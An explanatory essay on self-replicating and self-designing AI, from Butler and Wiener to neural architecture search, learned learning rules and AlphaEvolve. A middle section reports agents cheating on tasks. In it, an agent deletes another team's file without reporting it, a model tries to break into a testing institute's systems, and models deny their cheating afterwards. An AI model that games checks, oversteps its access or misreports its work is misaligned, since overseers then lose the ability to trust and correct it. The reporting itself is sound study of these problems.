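# Self-replicating and self-designing AI, and the prospect of machines replacing human work and life

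## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

Self-replicating AI is software that makes a separate, working copy of itself. Self-designing AI is software that does some of the work of designing AI systems, possibly including its own successors. Both ideas feed a worry that is older than the computer. People fear that once machines can make machines, humans will lose their work, then their say over what gets built, and perhaps eventually their place on the planet. This worry returned to the news in 2017, in a rather confused form.

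In January 2017, MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* reported that researchers at Google Brain, an AI research group inside Google, had used software to design a language-processing system that beat the published results of human-designed ones. The group's software had also produced image-recognition designs that rivalled the best human ones. The week before, Jeff Dean, who led the group, had asked a conference in California, "Can we eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise?" Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who had explored the idea in the 1990s, thought the method still needed too much computing power (800 graphics processors in Google's case) to be a practical way of replacing experts, even partially.

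Other outlets went further. ITPro ran the same story as *AI software learns to self-replicate*. Templeton wrote in *Google Reveals Automatic Machine Learning* that one AI could now direct another's development without input from a human engineer. In October, The Next Web's *Google's AI can create better machine-learning code* (2017) called the system a "self-replicating master". Four days later the website Futurism published a story, which MediaPost's *Google Machine Learning Software Learns To Replicate Itself* (2017) relayed.

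*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), the paper behind the news, describes two different kinds of program, and neither replicated itself. A tiny "controller" network, with two layers of 35 units each, proposed designs. The programs it designed had millions of adjustable numbers, sorted small photographs into categories, and could not have designed anything. Zoph and Le called each of these a "child" network, and used the word again when they explained the work to the public in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (Le and Zoph, 2017). The word may well have contributed to the headlines, but the child networks had neither the controller's layout nor its job.

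Human engineers also still chose the parts the controller could pick from, the photographs, and the score used to measure success. Three years later, *AutoML-Zero* (Real and Liang, 2020) still described the whole field as combining sophisticated components that people had designed by hand. Of the popular accounts, Tom's Hardware's *Google's AutoML AI Won't Destroy The World (Yet)* came closest to an accurate description when it suggested that "self-optimizing" might be a better word.

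### Some vocabulary

Clearing up this confusion requires a few terms, most of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines in much the same way. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. A weight is a number that represents the strength of the connection between two units. The network's architecture is which units exist and how they connect.

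Training sets the weights. The network processes an example or tries an action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the output will be a little better next time. Engineers call this deep learning when the network has many layers. The result, an architecture with its weights filled in, is a model. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, with limited human oversight, by taking actions such as running code. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and specialised staff.

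In these terms, Google's 2017 software searched for architectures. It trained each candidate with a standard learning algorithm that people had written, and that training produced the weights in the usual way.

### Four claims that the worry runs together

The word "replicate" was wrong, but the coverage had a deeper fault: it treated several different developments as one. There are at least four.

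1. A network learns its own rules, and nobody writes them down. Example: an image-recognition network comes to detect edges in its early layers and faces in its later ones, though no programmer has told it what an edge is.
2. Software designs the learning system. Example: the Google controller that proposed new architectures.
3. An AI system copies itself. Example: the neural "quine" of Hod Lipson and Oscar Chang, which The Next Web (2018) covered, a network that learns to output its own weights.
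4. An AI system builds a better successor. Example: a company's model does the research and runs the training that yield the company's next, more capable model.

Each claim can be true while the others are false, except that software cannot design a learning system unless learning systems exist. GoogleNet, an image-recognition network, learned its own rules, but according to Le and Zoph, people needed years of careful experimentation to design its architecture. A computer worm can copy itself across the world without learning or improving. An AI system could build a better successor without inventing a new architecture, by training an existing one with more data and compute. Much of the progress in AI up to about 2024 came from people doing this. The successor would not be a copy, because a copy would be no better than the original.

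Copying can lead to improvement through natural selection. *The Next Evolution* distinguishes machines that copy themselves faithfully from machines whose copies vary, so that natural selection can work on them, and from machines that design improved offspring on purpose. The economist Alfred Marshall described the evolutionary route as early as about 1867, in a talk to a Cambridge discussion society. He imagined a machine that made others like itself with small accidental differences, and the ones best at finding fuel lasted longest. Better machines would appear without anyone designing them. But this process needs variation, inheritance and competition for resources as well as copying. A program that merely duplicates its files involves no competition and, unless something corrupts the files, no variation.

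Later thinkers gave two of the claims their classic form. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself, and the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Popular discussion still tends to treat all the claims together. In a November 2017 interview reported in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'*, the physicist Stephen Hawking predicted that "someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself" and feared that such an AI would replace humans altogether. His wording leaves open whether self-copying or self-improvement would cause this.

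The writer of the ITPro story made the same slip on a smaller scale, asking whether AI researchers would still be relevant if their software "could recreate itself". Copying software is not what researchers do, so software that copied itself would not threaten them much. Dean was asking about software that does design work, which might.

### Butler's successors

The idea that machines might succeed us goes back to the years just after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman, read the book while farming sheep in New Zealand. In June 1863 he sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, and signed it "Cellarius".

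Butler argued that machines, from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, had developed much faster than animals and plants. Their usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays for living things, and some machines even kept a useless part as a trace of their ancestry. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves us. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

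Butler expected the machines to treat us well because they would need us to feed them, mend them and, above all, make more of them. He allowed that people might eventually give them reproductive organs, since people had every interest in doing so, but he could hardly imagine it. Even so, he ends his letter in The Press by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

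That last step confuses dependence with control. A society that cannot give up its machines depends on them, but it also depends on wheat, which does not control it. The analogy with Darwin is also weaker than it looks, because by Butler's own account people do the selecting, which makes machines more like cattle than like a rival species. His observation about reproduction still holds. As long as machines cannot make more machines without us, our disappearance would lead to theirs, and Butler saw that this protection could lapse.

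It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. The history *Babbage Meets Darwin* records that scholars disagree even on whether the letter supports Darwin or mocks him. Butler also kept changing his mind. In 1865 he described machines as extra limbs that had made people more capable. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he described them as parasites on human greed, with people paying to make them "breed better and better".

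Butler wrote little about wages in his letter. George Eliot brought the two fears together in 1879, in a chapter of her last book. Her narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put the less skilled out of work first, then the most intellectual. Finally humanity dies out, leaving the planet to busy machines with no consciousness. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin find the same pairing in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot". Čapek's robots begin as cheap factory labour and end in revolt. Butler's point about reproduction becomes part of the plot, because the robots cannot make more of themselves without a secret formula, and the surviving humans try to bargain with it.

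### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He had better evidence to work from than Butler. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) cites Butler and tries to refute the usual reply to him, that machines can produce only what people have put into them.

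Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. It began with a fixed way of scoring positions, then reviewed past games and changed how much each factor counted. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat its programmer. Wiener thought such a machine was already outside its maker's fully effective control, though it could still weigh only the factors on its list and was clumsy in the end game.

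The danger Wiener drew from this has two parts. The first is that machines act faster than people can follow, so a person may understand what a machine is doing only after it has done it, too late for criticism to be of use. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator also needs information to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are.

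The second part is that a machine pursues the goal people have given it, which may be a poor version of the goal they had. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he thinks to stop it. He also described a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games and wins on points while sacrificing national survival. He wrote that if we cannot step in once the machine is running, the goal we give it has to be the one we actually want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

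This argument depends only on the first of the four claims. Wiener's machines are fast, and all except the bottle factory learn, but none of them copy themselves or build successors.

The best-placed critic was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program and replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes his central argument. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, barring rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

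Samuel was right that machines have no will of their own, but Wiener's argument did not depend on their having one. Wiener's bottle factory causes trouble by doing exactly what its program specifies. The two men differed over whether a person who writes the rules of a learning machine can know, in time to act, where those rules will lead. Samuel assumed that whatever follows from the rules still belongs to the programmer. That seems fair as a claim about responsibility, but his own program was evidence that programmers cannot always predict what their rules will produce.

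### Losing work and losing control

Wiener also worried about jobs, but he argued for that worry separately. *The Human Use of Human Beings* predicts "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory labour. The forecast assumes only that machines will do the work reliably and cost less than the people who do it now, not that they will surprise anyone.

Samuel (1981) wrote in drafts of a review, which he sent to a colleague, that Wiener's fears about automation were "largely unjustified", but he thought Wiener's assessment of the automatic factory's effect on society was "still valid". He added that computers would already be displacing more office workers than factory workers if the economy's demand for data processing were not growing.

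A person can hold that combination of views, or the reverse, because the two losses come about in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction risk and labour market effects as systemic risks, which arise from widespread use. Machines could put millions out of work while remaining under their owners' control, and a system could escape control in a laboratory without anyone losing a job. The evidence also differs, since wages, hiring figures and the prices of tasks help in assessing job losses but are almost no help in assessing whether an agent will accept correction.

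A system that nobody can correct might still do little damage, as most runaway programs have. An argument that such a system would end humanity has to explain why machines would harm people or crowd them out, and how the machines would keep running with no one to build the chips or run the power stations. Self-copying matters most here, but the machines would have to reproduce their hardware as well as their software, and Butler's machines needed people to make the hardware.

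Losing work could still contribute to losing control, because people who stop doing a job tend to forget how to check it, and workers whom nobody needs have less power to object to what the owners build. Neither the checkers program nor the Google controller is evidence for this, since the claim is about skills and political power.

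## If a network learns its own rules, what does the programmer still do?

The programmer still decides almost everything except the rules. A program with a single weight is enough to illustrate this.

Suppose a two-kilometre taxi ride costs $6, and someone wants a program that predicts fares. Traditionally, a programmer finds out that the taxi company charges $3 a kilometre and writes the rule "multiply the distance by 3" by hand. Anyone who opens the program can see the 3 and change it when prices go up.

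The other way is to let the program find the number. The programmer writes y = wx, where x is the distance, y is the fare and w is a weight that starts at some arbitrary value. The programmer also supplies an example, x = 2 and y = 6, and chooses how to measure the error, often as the squared error, (wx − y)². Training changes w to make this error smaller.

### One weight, worked through

Let w start at 1. The program predicts a fare of $2, which is $4 too low, so the squared error is 16. To find out which way to move w, the learning algorithm computes the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as w changes. Calculus gives 2x(wx − y), which here is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that the error falls as w rises, so w should go up. The algorithm multiplies the gradient by a "step size" that the programmer has chosen, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w:

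w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

Then it does the same again from the new value.

| Step | w | Predicted fare | Squared error | Gradient | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 | 2.984 |
| 4 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 | 2.9968 |

The distance from 3 shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. This procedure is gradient descent, and nobody typed the 3.

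But the programmer typed everything else, and each choice affects the result. If the example uses $8 instead of $6, the weight goes to 4. If the step size is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, and keeps getting further from the correct value.

The formula matters too. Perhaps the company really charges a flat $4 plus $1 a kilometre, which also comes to $6 for two kilometres. The formula y = wx has no term for a flat charge, so the trained program will quote $30 for a ten-kilometre ride that costs $14. Training would not reveal this mistake, because the error on the only example is almost zero.

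### From one weight to trillions

The largest language models have trillions of weights, but the procedure is much the same. The examples are stretches of text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the error is large if the actual next word got a low probability. A method called backpropagation calculates the gradient for every weight at once, and the algorithm adjusts each weight slightly. Training repeats this over trillions of words.

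Developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader scores the attempt. The algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla, gave this way of making programs its name in *Software 2.0* (2017). He compared training to compiling, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. In Software 2.0, the source code is the data and the network's architecture, and the compiled program is the weights. When a network fails on a rare case, engineers add examples of that case and retrain it instead of correcting a line of code. Karpathy expected teams to split into a large group of "2.0 programmers", who label and clean data, and a few conventional programmers, who maintain the tools.

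Karpathy also predicted that the method would spread to tasks where a program is hard to write but easy to test repeatedly. Go was an example at the time. His prediction is still a good guide to where AI does well, and it makes the testing very important.

The essay did not predict that people would also program finished models by instructing them in English, which Karpathy later called "Software 3.0" (Trencseni, 2025, *Karpathy*). It also did not predict that networks would write so much conventional code, a subject for later sections.

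### What people still decide

Somebody has to settle at least six things before a model reaches the public. AI systems now help with all of them, to very different degrees.

| Decision | What people still settle | What AI systems now do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which text, images and tasks go in and which stay out | Filter and label data; write practice problems and worked answers, known as synthetic data |
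| Objective | What counts as success, and what sort of character the model should have | Grade answers, or compare two answers against principles that people wrote |
| Architecture | The general layout, and how large a model the budget allows | Search for better layouts |
| Training procedure | The learning algorithm, the order of the stages, the compute for each | Write much of the code and watch the runs |
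| Tests | What to look for and what result is good enough | Play the part of users and attackers; read the transcripts |
| Release | Whether to release the model, to whom and with what limits | Help to gather the evidence |

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staff still do this work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's researchers develop the methods, environments and datasets that train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. They also work out the "persona" they want the model to have, which is very different from writing rules in code.

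In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes how people and AI share one of these jobs. AISI set out to measure how often models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. It used a language model to read the full record of each run and flag any cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and compared its results with cheating they had found by hand. Staff also read transcripts themselves before AISI publishes any score for a model's abilities.

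In that arrangement, AI does most of the reading, while people decide what counts as cheating and check the AI's work. Grading during training is harder to supervise this way because a model produces far more answers than people could look at. People then shape the model mostly through the principles or grading program they wrote beforehand. If the grader misses some kind of bad answer, training can reinforce it for a long time before anybody notices.

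### What researchers can read in the weights

In the fare program, a weight of 3 means $3 a kilometre, but a single weight in a large model means almost nothing on its own. An engineer who reads the model's code will learn how the numbers combine, but very little about what the model will do. Karpathy expected that people would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they didn't, and people have mostly chosen the more accurate model.

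Interpretability research tries to recover an explanation from the numbers inside a network. Two of the leading teams have recently adopted more modest goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand fully how networks work.

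Lindsey gives urgency as a reason. The easiest way to follow a model has been to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

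Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method for translating activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, into plain English explanations. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, on the theory that the text must then contain much of the same information.

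When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the method's explanation included the rhyme "rabbit" before the model had written it. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations. The method also helped researchers find the training data that had made an early version of the model answer some English questions in other languages.

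Anthropic also tried the method on a harder problem. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, which lay behind dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor then tried to identify the motive. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it. This was a large improvement, but the auditor still usually failed to find a motive that researchers had put there.

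The explanations can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model was processing. People can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that nothing in the training procedure explicitly encourages explanations to be faithful or even readable, though they become more informative as training goes on. The method also takes too much computation to run over every word of a long transcript.

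In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons (the units of a network) too early. They had found neurons that each seemed to do unrelated jobs, including a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes these findings to faults in the early networks and weak tools.

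In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could make sense of about 1.7% of a model's neurons. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, suggest that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also reports that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

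Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. The Information describes the work as controversial in its article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Even if the hypothesis holds up, a list of what each neuron responds to is only a start, because an engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file has to follow how thousands of neurons acted together.

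People can sometimes find out why a model did a particular thing, especially if they already suspect something. But nobody can yet inspect a leading model and confirm that it contains no rule its makers would object to.

### Passing the test and missing the point

The fare program matched its only example but would still have overcharged for a longer ride, and Wiener's bottle factory likewise met its target but not its owner's intent. Agents add a further difficulty because they can tamper with the test itself. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, so if an agent makes a program pass its tests by typing in the expected answers, and the grader does not notice, training will make that trick more likely next time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this "reward hacking" as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

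How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, gave rates for 20 models. Each model works as an agent on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and its score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

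OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Four models whose weights anyone can download ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company, cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

Small differences near the top of this ranking mean little, since Faisal gives the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be due to chance. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of the things people ask agents to do, so 0.8% can't be taken as the chance that an agent will cheat in a particular office. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

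The spread is encouraging in one way, since it suggests that developers' choices make a big difference. Google made both the worst model on the list and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

But nobody has got the cheating rate to zero. All of the models that AISI checked tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, at 14.1%. These tests ask models to break into simulated systems, so cheating is harder to distinguish from the task than in most work. In one case, though, the model clearly went beyond the task. The institute had set up the task wrongly, making it impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service on the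 open internet to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models about it afterwards did not help much. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Often their written reasoning did not mention the cheat. Efroni plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on anyone's judgement.

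Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. When agents were told that anything passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did.

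### The people behind "no programmer"

A fair objection to talk of machines that learn without a programmer is that it leaves out many people. People wrote most of the text and took the photographs that models learn from. Others label data, grade answers, write test questions and keep the computers running. The paper on turning activations into text has twenty authors.

Some of this work takes many people and pays poorly. Gray Swan runs public "red teaming" contests, in which people try to get models to break their rules, and it uses the successful attacks in its tests. In one contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in twelve days, and 1,179 of them succeeded against at least one model. The company has paid over $1 million in prizes for 19 contests since September 2024, or about 12 cents for each of the 8.5 million conversations it counts.

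People are still responsible for a system that learns its own rules, because they chose the data and the grader, and a company decided to release the result. Saying that a harmful model taught itself leaves out these decisions, which a court or a regulator would ask about.

It does much less to answer the worry about control. Ten thousand people can each supply examples without knowing what rule the network will learn from them. In the same way, the person who wrote down the $6 fare did not choose between the two price lists that fit it. Most of these people also have no say over what the model is for. A contestant who finds a weakness can report it, but someone at the developer decides whether to fix it before release.

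The objection doesn't guarantee that the work will last, either. Karpathy thought data labellers would be the programmers of the new era. Models now do some of the labelling and much of the grading, and companies have a reason to hand over more of this work, since a model can grade all night at a fraction of the price.

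## Can software design learning algorithms without a human engineer?

Software can partly do this. It has found architectures and learning algorithms that nobody had written down, and some beat the human designs of their time. But people still decided what the software could change and what counted as better, and the disagreement is mostly about how much those decisions matter.

The taxi program can illustrate how such a search works. Its programmer chose the formula y = wx, but the company charged a flat $4 plus $1 a kilometre. Gradient descent can't fix that mistake because it changes only w, but a second program could try other formulas. Suppose the programmer has records of three rides: 2 km for $6, 10 km for $14 and 5 km for $9. The search trains each formula on the 2 km and 10 km rides and tests it on the 5 km ride. With y = wx, the best w is about 1.46, which gives a fare of $7.31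 for the test ride. With y = wx + b, training gives w = 1 and b = 4, which produces the correct fare of $9. The search keeps the better formula, makes altered versions of it, and tests those.

Automated algorithm design means software that searches for programs in place of a human designer. Nearly all of it follows the same loop:

1. Propose a candidate program.
2. Run it. If it is a learning system, this means training it.
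3. Score the result with an evaluator, which is the test that ranks the candidates.
4. Keep the best candidates.
5. Vary them to get new ones, and go back to step 2.

In the taxi example, the evaluator is the 5 km ride. If the company charges double at night and all three rides were during the day, the loop will end up with a formula that is wrong at night, and running it longer won't fix the error.

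### Choosing an architecture

In 2016, Zoph and Le built a controller network that designed image-recognition networks by choosing from short lists. For each layer, it chose the number of filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), their height and their width, each from four options. That gives 64 possibilities per layer, or about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, not counting the connections between layers, which the controller also chose.

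Each child network trained on 45,000 small photographs and then took a test on 5,000 others. Its accuracy, cubed, became the controller's reward R. Reinforcement learning then changed the controller's weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log P

Here P is the probability the controller gave to the choices it made, ∇ log P is the direction that would make those choices more likely, and b is a running average of earlier results. A design that does better than average makes R − b positive, so the controller becomes more likely to make similar choices. A worse one has the opposite effect.

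The search ran on 800 graphics processors, each training one child network at a time. It took two weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The controller tried 12,800 architectures, and its best design had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47% of the test photographs. The closest human design had an error rate of 3.74%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer of the controller's design themselves, which made the network about five times larger and reduced its error rate to 3.65%. The 3.65% result that made the news was therefore partly human work. A more compact version of the human design had a lower error rate, 3.46%.

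The search did better on a language task. Zoph and Le measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The best earlier network scored 66.0, and a network of about the same size with the new design scored 64.0.

It was less clear how much the controller contributed. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random and dropped the unpromising ones early. On the photographs, the best random design had an error of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On the language task, the perplexities were 56.4 and 56.3 respectively. DARTS, a newer method, still beat this simple random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also examined twelve recent papers from the main conferences and found that none gave enough material to reproduce its results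 exactly.

In Zoph and Le's own comparison on the language task, their controller had clearly beaten random search. The main change by 2019 was in the search space, the set of designs a search can reach. Researchers now usually searched for one small block and stacked copies of it to make a full network. Real and Liang point out that people had constructed these spaces to be dense with good solutions. If most of the designs are decent, how the software chooses among them doesn't matter very much, and the people who defined the search space have done much of the designing.

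### Starting from almost nothing

Real and Liang's own project, AutoML-Zero, removed the ready-made parts. Each candidate was a short program with three functions, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the right answers. The functions began empty, and each line added to them applied one of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix. Real and Liang included only mathematics that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

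The search then imitated evolution. The evaluator trained each program on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart in shrunken photographs, and measured its accuracy. At each step the software took ten programs at random from a population of up to a thousand, copied the most accurate one and usually made a random change to the copy. The change might add or delete a line, replace a whole function with random instructions, or alter one input. The software then removed the oldest program from the population.

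Good programs are extremely rare among all possible programs. Real and Liang tried random search on the easy problem of fitting a straight line to data, and even gave it the right operations and the right number of lines of code. Only one random program in ten million beat the standard method. Evolution does better because it can build on partial successes, but it still needs many attempts. The main experiments used 10,000 processor cores for five days, and each core could test thousands of programs a second, which suggests a total of around ten trillion candidates.

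An early experiment shows how strongly the evaluator shapes the outcome. Real and Liang generated practice data with a small neural network and used evolutionary search to find a program that could match the network. When the evaluator used a single data set, the winning program contained the network's weights as constants. Memorising no longer worked once the evaluator used many data sets, each from a network with different weights, and the search produced a program that learned by backpropagation.

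When the search used the full list of operations and real photographs, the evolved programs beat a hand-designed two-layer network in 13 of 20 runs. The best program scored 84.06% on the final test, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network. Several techniques that engineers already used had evolved in it: adding noise to the inputs, multiplying inputs together, scaling the gradient to a fixed length, and combining the weights from every step of training to make the final predictions. The techniques that evolved also depended on the task. A step size that shrinks over time appeared in all 30 runs when training had to be quick, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time.

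AutoML-Zero could not have reached the best systems of 2020, which were far ahead of two-layer networks. It had no loops, so it had to find each layer separately, and it handled one example at a time, which ruled out methods that work on batches. Real and Liang also spent a lot of time working out what the winning programs did. Sometimes a line produced a useful value by coincidence on the practice tasks, and they had to find and replace it by hand before the program would work on other tasks.

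### A learned learning rule

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for changing an agent's weights after it has acted and received a reward. DQN, a well-known rule from 2015, has the agent predict how much reward will eventually follow from each action. It then moves each prediction towards the reward that came next plus its prediction for the new situation. People worked out such rules through years of trial and error.

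In *disco rl*, the project page for their Nature article, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe replacing the formula with a neural network. This "meta-network" takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The agents also make extra predictions that have no assigned meaning, so the rule can develop its own use for them.

A large population of agents plays games, and every agent learns by the meta-network's current learning rule. The software then calculates how small changes to the meta-network's weights would have changed the agents' performance, and adjusts the weights to improve it. The rule starts out random, and agents gradually learn better with it.

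Oh and colleagues first trained a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, reports that Disco57 outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on those games. It also worked on two collections of games not used in its training. Oh and colleagues then added these collections to the training set, which produced a stronger rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. On a number of these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods. They also worked for agents much larger than those used in the original training. Some of the unlabelled predictions tracked coming events, such as large rewards.

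This is better evidence for automated design than AutoML-Zero, because the rules could compete with current methods and also worked on unfamiliar games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes an earlier system that learned its rule from much simpler tasks. Oh and colleagues found that adding more games and more varied ones made the rule stronger.

However, how well the rule compares with human ones depends on the conditions. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small-scale study by an independent researcher, tested Disco103 against DQN on six games, using small agents that learned from lists of numbers instead of images. DQN did better on four games and Disco103 on two, including Qbert, where it averaged 874 points to DQN's 409. These conditions differed from those in which Oh and colleagues had developed Disco103, with larger agents that learned from images over many more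 steps. But an engineer with a small budget might well find the old human rule more useful.

The new rule is itself a network, so an engineer can't read it as an equation. Its weights are public, but they are about as hard to interpret as those of any other network.

### Language models in the loop

Random changes to a program usually break it. A language model trained on large amounts of code can suggest changes that at least look sensible, which has made the loop far more practical.

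*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system of this kind, FunSearch. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which concerns a grid where every point has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line, and mathematicians want to know how large it can be. The researchers wrote most of the program, which starts with no points and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch had to find only the function that assigns the priorities.

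At each step, FunSearch gave the language model two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, and had it write the next version. The evaluator then ran the new program and scored it, discarding it if it crashed or broke the rules. With around a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known.

The researchers then read the code. On a related problem, they noticed that the winning function treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, a property they had not built in, and used this to get even better results. This would have been much harder if the result had been a set of network weights.

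AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite whole codebases, and Google has used it in AI development. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Automated experiments did in days what used to take experts weeks. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time.

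AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so in a limited sense the software was helping to build its own successors. But a 1% saving in training time makes Gemini slightly cheaper to train without making it more capable, and a faster way of doing the same arithmetic isn't a new learning algorithm.

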